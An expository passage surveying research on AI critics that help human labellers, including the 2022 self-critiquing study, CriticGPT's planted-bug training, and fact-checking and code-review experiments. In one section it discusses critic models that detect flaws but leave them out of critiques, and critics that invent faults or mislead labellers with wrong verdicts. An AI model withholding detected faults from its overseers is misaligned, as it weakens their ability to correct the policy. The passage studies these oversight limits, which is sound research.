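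The evaluation of RCO separated the two roles better. A Qwen model gave the rewards during training, and GPT-4, known solutions, program tests and people assessed the results. The researchers also trained critics with different judges, and in one case the critic judged the refinements itself. With nearly every judge, GPT-4 preferred the refinements to the first answers 82% to 84% of the time. Only the critic trained with PairRM, the least accurate judge they tried, did clearly worse. The choice of judge may therefore matter little as long as the judge is reasonably accurate, although GPT-4 would have missed any faults that both it and the training judge overlook.

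## AI-written critiques that help human labellers

A model can help the labeller rather than replace them by proposing flaws in an answer. The labeller checks each one before judging the answer. For the Moon answer, the model might write, "The Earth's shadow does not cause the crescent." A labeller can confirm this in a minute with an encyclopedia, but one who shared the misconception would not have thought to look it up without the critique.

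This division of work pays only if checking a flaw is easier than finding one. The labeller also has to check suggestions that turn out to be wrong, so

time per confirmed flaw = time to check one suggestion / share of suggestions that are valid

Suppose a labeller needs eight minutes to find a flaw unaided and two minutes to check a suggested one. If half the suggestions are valid, each confirmed flaw takes four minutes on average. If only one in five is valid, it takes ten, and the labeller would be faster working alone. This calculation leaves out the flaws that the model misses and the false ones that the labeller accepts.

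### Single flaws in summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested AI-written critiques as an aid to human labellers at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. The task was to summarise one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story. In one example, a model wrote that a story took place in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was, "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game."

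Labellers wrote the critiques for training. Each had to name a single flaw as specifically as possible, so that a reader could accept or reject it separately. Labellers listed the flaws roughly from most to least serious and graded each as minor, medium, major or critical. Saunders and colleagues then fine-tuned a model to write summaries, criticise them, and predict whether a labeller would find a given critique helpful.

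The training passages had fewer than 2,048 tokens. For the test, the researchers chose passages of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens because they expected help to make more difference with longer texts. They noticed no decline in the critiques at these lengths. Some labellers criticised summaries unaided. Others saw eight suggestions from the model, minus any duplicates, starting with those the model predicted would be most helpful. These labellers could adopt a suggestion with one click and then edit it.

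Labellers found about 50% more flaws with AI-written suggestions than without them, in about the same time. They edited only 15.3% of the suggestions they adopted. An earlier trial compared different numbers of suggestions. The last column of the table shows the time per critique.

| Suggestions shown | Minutes per answer | Critiques per answer | Minutes per critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.27 | 0.74 | 8.5 |
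| 4 | 5.82 | 1.06 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 6.26 | 1.31 | 4.8 |

To check whether labellers found more flaws simply by accepting whatever the model suggested, Saunders and colleagues had some labellers write misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to spot. Other labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with suggestions and 27% without. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the critiques made with suggestions valid, compared with 73% of those made without, so suggestions had hardly made labellers less careful. But labellers with suggestions submitted more critiques, so invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary, while valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96.

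The largest increase was in minor flaws, and Saunders and colleagues concede that some were nit-picking. The result also does not show whether critiques are easier to judge than answers. When labellers compared critiques, they agreed with each other about 75% of the time, no more often than when they compared summaries.

Critiques helped less with comparing answers, the task that standard RLHF depends on. In an early experiment, critiques made labellers faster at choosing between two answers. Human-written critiques also brought a single labeller's choices significantly closer to those of a group of five. The improvement from model-written critiques was too small to distinguish from chance, and the researchers moved on to the task of finding flaws.

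### Flaws that a model detects but does not explain

A labeller can check only the flaws that the critic mentions, so Saunders and colleagues tested whether their model mentioned every flaw it could detect. The model wrote two summaries, and they tried two ways of picking the better one. In the first, the model estimated the probability that each summary had any flaw, and they kept the summary with the lower probability. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each summary, a person judged how serious the criticism was, and they kept the summary with the less serious criticism.

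For summaries, picking by critique worked less well than picking by the model's own estimate, and larger models did not narrow the gap. This suggests that the critiques left out some of what the model could detect. A person who saw eight critiques of each summary chose better than with one, but still seemed to do worse than the model's own estimate. On addition problems and a reading test, picking by critique worked better than picking by the estimate.

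This gap matters for training because a policy can keep any fault that the critic detects but never explains to the labeller. However, Saunders and colleagues point out that the gap could exist without hidden faults, since a model might predict a flaw it hasn't found by recognising the style of a labeller whose answers often have flaws.

### Training a critic on planted bugs

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to code. Its critic, CriticGPT, was a GPT-4-family model trained with RLHF, with labellers ranking critiques instead of answers.

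Labellers can't rank critiques reliably if they don't know what is wrong with the code. McAleese and colleagues therefore had them plant bugs in ChatGPT's programs and describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. In one example, a labeller altered a function that was meant to create several separate lists. Every entry now pointed to the same list, so editing one would change them all. Labellers also had to check that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three tries, which made the bugs subtler.

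The labeller then ranked three model-written critiques and their own description of the bug. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train CriticGPT with PPO. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse in automated tests. The researchers suspect this was because labellers agreed less about critiques when they had no known bug to look for.

For comparison, labellers with a median of five years' Python experience reviewed programs themselves. They could run the code and look things up, and took a median of about 50 minutes per critique. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than they did, and other labellers preferred its critiques more than 80% of the time. Even ChatGPT, without special training as a critic, caught more planted bugs than these paid reviewers. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the small number of comments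 the reviewers wrote and, to a lesser extent, to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries.

Testing on planted bugs gives CriticGPT an advantage, because it trained on bugs of the same kind. The researchers also used errors that ChatGPT had made by itself and a labeller had already caught, which gives people an advantage. Labellers still preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. They also preferred them to ChatGPT's critiques in 63% of cases, and OpenAI's summary of the project gives this second result.

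### Completeness and invented faults

A critique that lists ten problems is more likely to include the real bug than one that lists two, but it is also more likely to include trivial or invented problems. In one published example, a function should open only files inside a folder called "/safedir". The function checks whether the file's path begins with those characters, so a file in a folder called "/safedir-old" would also pass. CriticGPT identified this security hole, but it also criticized the function for opening files only for reading, which is not really a fault.

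McAleese and colleagues used a search procedure to control this trade-off. It works as follows:

1. The critic has to begin by quoting a passage of the code. It writes four versions of a critique from there.
2. The reward model scores the four versions, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The critic has to quote another passage and comment on it, again in four versions for each critique that the program kept.
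4. After four rounds there are 28 critiques, and the program picks the one with the highest value of

value = reward model's score + m × number of passages criticised

The number m sets how much each criticised passage adds to a critique's value. Suppose one critique has a score of 2.0 and criticises two passages, and another has a score of 1.5 and criticises five. With m = 0.1, their values are 2.2 and 2.0, so the shorter critique ranks higher, but with m = 0.3 they are 2.6 and 3.0, so the longer one does. The researchers tried four settings, which gave critiques averaging two to five comments, and for most results used the setting that averaged four comments. A developer can change m without retraining the critic.

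Nobody knows which setting is best for RLHF. To find out, a developer would have to collect separate labels and train a separate policy for each setting, which McAleese and colleagues considered too expensive. The best setting probably varies with the task. In a security review, a missed hole can do more harm than ten pointless remarks, but when a labeller is checking a correct proof, an invented error may lead them to reject the proof.

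A general model without such tuning can make many suggestions and still miss most of what people would raise. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT reviewed 179 proposed software changes for which human reviewers had suggested 447 improvements. It made only 10% of those suggestions. It also raised many other issues, about 40% of which were meaningful. At that rate, a reviewer would check an average of 2.5 extra suggestions to find a useful one, and would still have to find most of the human reviewers' points without help.

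### Person, model and both together

McAleese and colleagues also gave labellers CriticGPT's critique as a draft to edit. The table compares the three ways of writing a critique, using ChatGPT's naturally occurring errors.

| | Person alone | CriticGPT alone | Person with CriticGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred to a critique by a person alone | 50%, by definition | 62.8% | 60.4% |
| Critiques that cover all serious problems | Fewest | Substantially more | About as many as CriticGPT |
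| Critiques with an invented problem | Fewest | More | In between |

Labellers often kept or deleted the model's comments but rarely added their own, so they removed some false criticism without finding much that CriticGPT had missed. At a given level of completeness, critiques by labellers working with CriticGPT contained fewer invented or trivial faults than CriticGPT's own critiques did at any setting of the search. But adding a person did not help catch more bugs, and the difference between 62.8% and 60.4% is within the margin of error.

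A critic can also direct labellers to answers that need a second look. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that one labeller had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second labeller read the answer and the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second labeller confirmed a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second labellers gave such low ratings to 6% of the "flawless" answers. The two groups differ because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. The critique may also have influenced the second labeller's judgement. Still, checking flagged answers first seems a better use of a labeller's time than rechecking at random.

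Critiques by an early version of the critic made no significant difference on very hard problems. Labellers had 20 minutes to pick, without running the code, which of two solutions to a competition problem passed the tests. The researchers had generated many solutions to find pairs this difficult, but used only one critique of each, and they suspect that the critic needed more computation.

None of these experiments trained a policy on the assisted labels. McAleese and colleagues assume that catching more bugs leads to a better policy, but warn that critics may introduce consistent biases. Both OpenAI projects used models that are now several generations old.

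### Help that misleads

A more recent experiment shows that what labellers are shown matters a great deal. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini for factual errors. For each sentence, a model searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed with the majority verdict.

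The model judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual labellers and 80.6% for a majority vote among several labellers. But on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower, the majority vote was more accurate, at 71.3% against the model's 60.5%. Jain and colleagues therefore sent only those sentences to people and accepted the model's judgement on the rest. This raised accuracy over the whole set to 89.3%, with people checking about 15% of the sentences.

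They then tried nine kinds of help on the difficult sentences. The table shows the average accuracy of individual labellers for three conditions.

| What labellers saw | When the model's verdict was right | When the model's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly below 61.5% |

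The full explanation helped most when the model was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. Because the model was wrong about 40% of the time on these sentences, the losses largely cancelled the gains. Only the search results and quoted evidence, shown without reasoning or a verdict, significantly improved accuracy overall. When Jain and colleagues collected more labels with this kind of help and took a majority vote, accuracy on the whole set reached 91.3%.

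They also had the model argue for both verdicts side by side. Labellers were no longer misled, but they didn't benefit either, and may have ignored the arguments.

In a later round with the same pool of labellers, individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing evidence no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and showing the full output with its confidence score made labellers less accurate. Jain and colleagues attribute the change to practice, though less accurate labellers may also have dropped out. A critic that helped beginners may therefore not help experienced labellers.

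These results concern verdicts on single facts, while a written critique usually combines evidence, reasoning and a verdict. They suggest that a critic for factual claims should quote the relevant source and leave the conclusion to the labeller. This would help less with a gap in a proof, where the evidence is the reasoning itself.

A shared critique can also make people agree without making them right. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a conference paper based on the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings of one paper are weak evidence, but the same effect would be a problem in labelling. If three labellers read the same critique and accept the same invented fault, a majority vote will not remove it, and their high agreement will make the label look reliable.

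### Whether a critique is easier to judge

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested the assumption behind all this work. One group of people answered multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams. A second group criticised two of those answers and gave their own. A third group saw two answers and two of the critiques, and judged the critiques before answering.

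In mathematics, accuracy rose from 66.3% for people working alone to 82.5% for those judging answers and 90.6% for those judging critiques. Each stage built on earlier people's work, so a fairer comparison is with a vote among five independent answers, which takes about the same total effort and was 81.8% accurate. In English reading, judging critiques reached 60.9%, compared with 55.8% for the five-answer vote and 60.8% for a vote among critics. Later stages took less time in only some tasks. In Chinese reading, judging critiques took 10 minutes, compared with 18 for answering alone, but in mathematics each stage took about 15 minutes.

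The researchers then had people judge answers and critiques from Qwen2.5-72B. On hard mathematics questions, people alone scored 43.8% and the model scored 63.3%. People who saw two of the model's answers scored 68.8%, and those who also saw its critiques scored 70.3%. When the researchers added critiques of the critiques, the score fell to 65.6%. There were only 64 questions, so each one changes the score by 1.6 points and these differences are uncertain. The results suggest that people can sometimes improve on a model that outperforms them, but offer little support for adding more layers of critique.

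### The work that remains

A critic reduces the work of searching and writing. In McAleese and colleagues' training data, human descriptions of planted bugs averaged 126 tokens, or about 95 words, which takes about six minutes to write at 15 words a minute. If the critiques that took 50 minutes were of similar length, their writers spent most of that time understanding the program and looking for bugs. Even with a critic's help, the labeller still has to understand enough of the program to tell whether a suggestion is right.

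Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, measured how much time reviewers could still save. They planted 48 problems in 12 short programs and had 29 developers write 72 reviews. They asked each developer for three reviews: one without help, one that started from a GPT-4 review, and one that started from a review listing every planted problem. The researchers had prepared the reviews listing every problem themselves but presented them as machine-written.

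Neither kind of help saved time, because developers had to interpret each comment and check it in the code. Even reviews in which every comment was correct saved no time, so reducing the number of invented faults would not by itself have made the work faster. Developers might have saved time by trusting the reviews without checking them, but then their verdicts would have added nothing.

Developers kept 89% of the problems that GPT-4 reported and concentrated on the lines it pointed to. They reported more minor problems than in reviews written without help, but the number of serious problems did not increase. The experiment was small and GPT-4 is an old model, but *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a benchmark of newer code-reviewing systems, still cites the experiment as a reason not to trust these systems' reviews too readily.

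Users' opinions of such tools don't show how many bugs the tools miss. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) describes a later OpenAI system that reviews every proposed change to the company's internal code. More than 80% of developers' reactions to its comments were positive, but developers couldn't rate a bug that the system never mentioned. The system did much better when it could read the whole codebase than when it saw only the changed lines, so a good critic may need a large context window even if its critiques are short. Trębacz also warns that developers may come to rely on the system too much.

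Labellers have more trouble guarding against a flaw the critic misses than one it invents. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), a study of people labelling medical images with AI help, points out that they get no cue to look again when the AI raises no alert. Asking labellers for their own verdict before they see the critique could help, and Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance. But the labeller then has to search the answer unaided, which is much of the work the critic was supposed to save.
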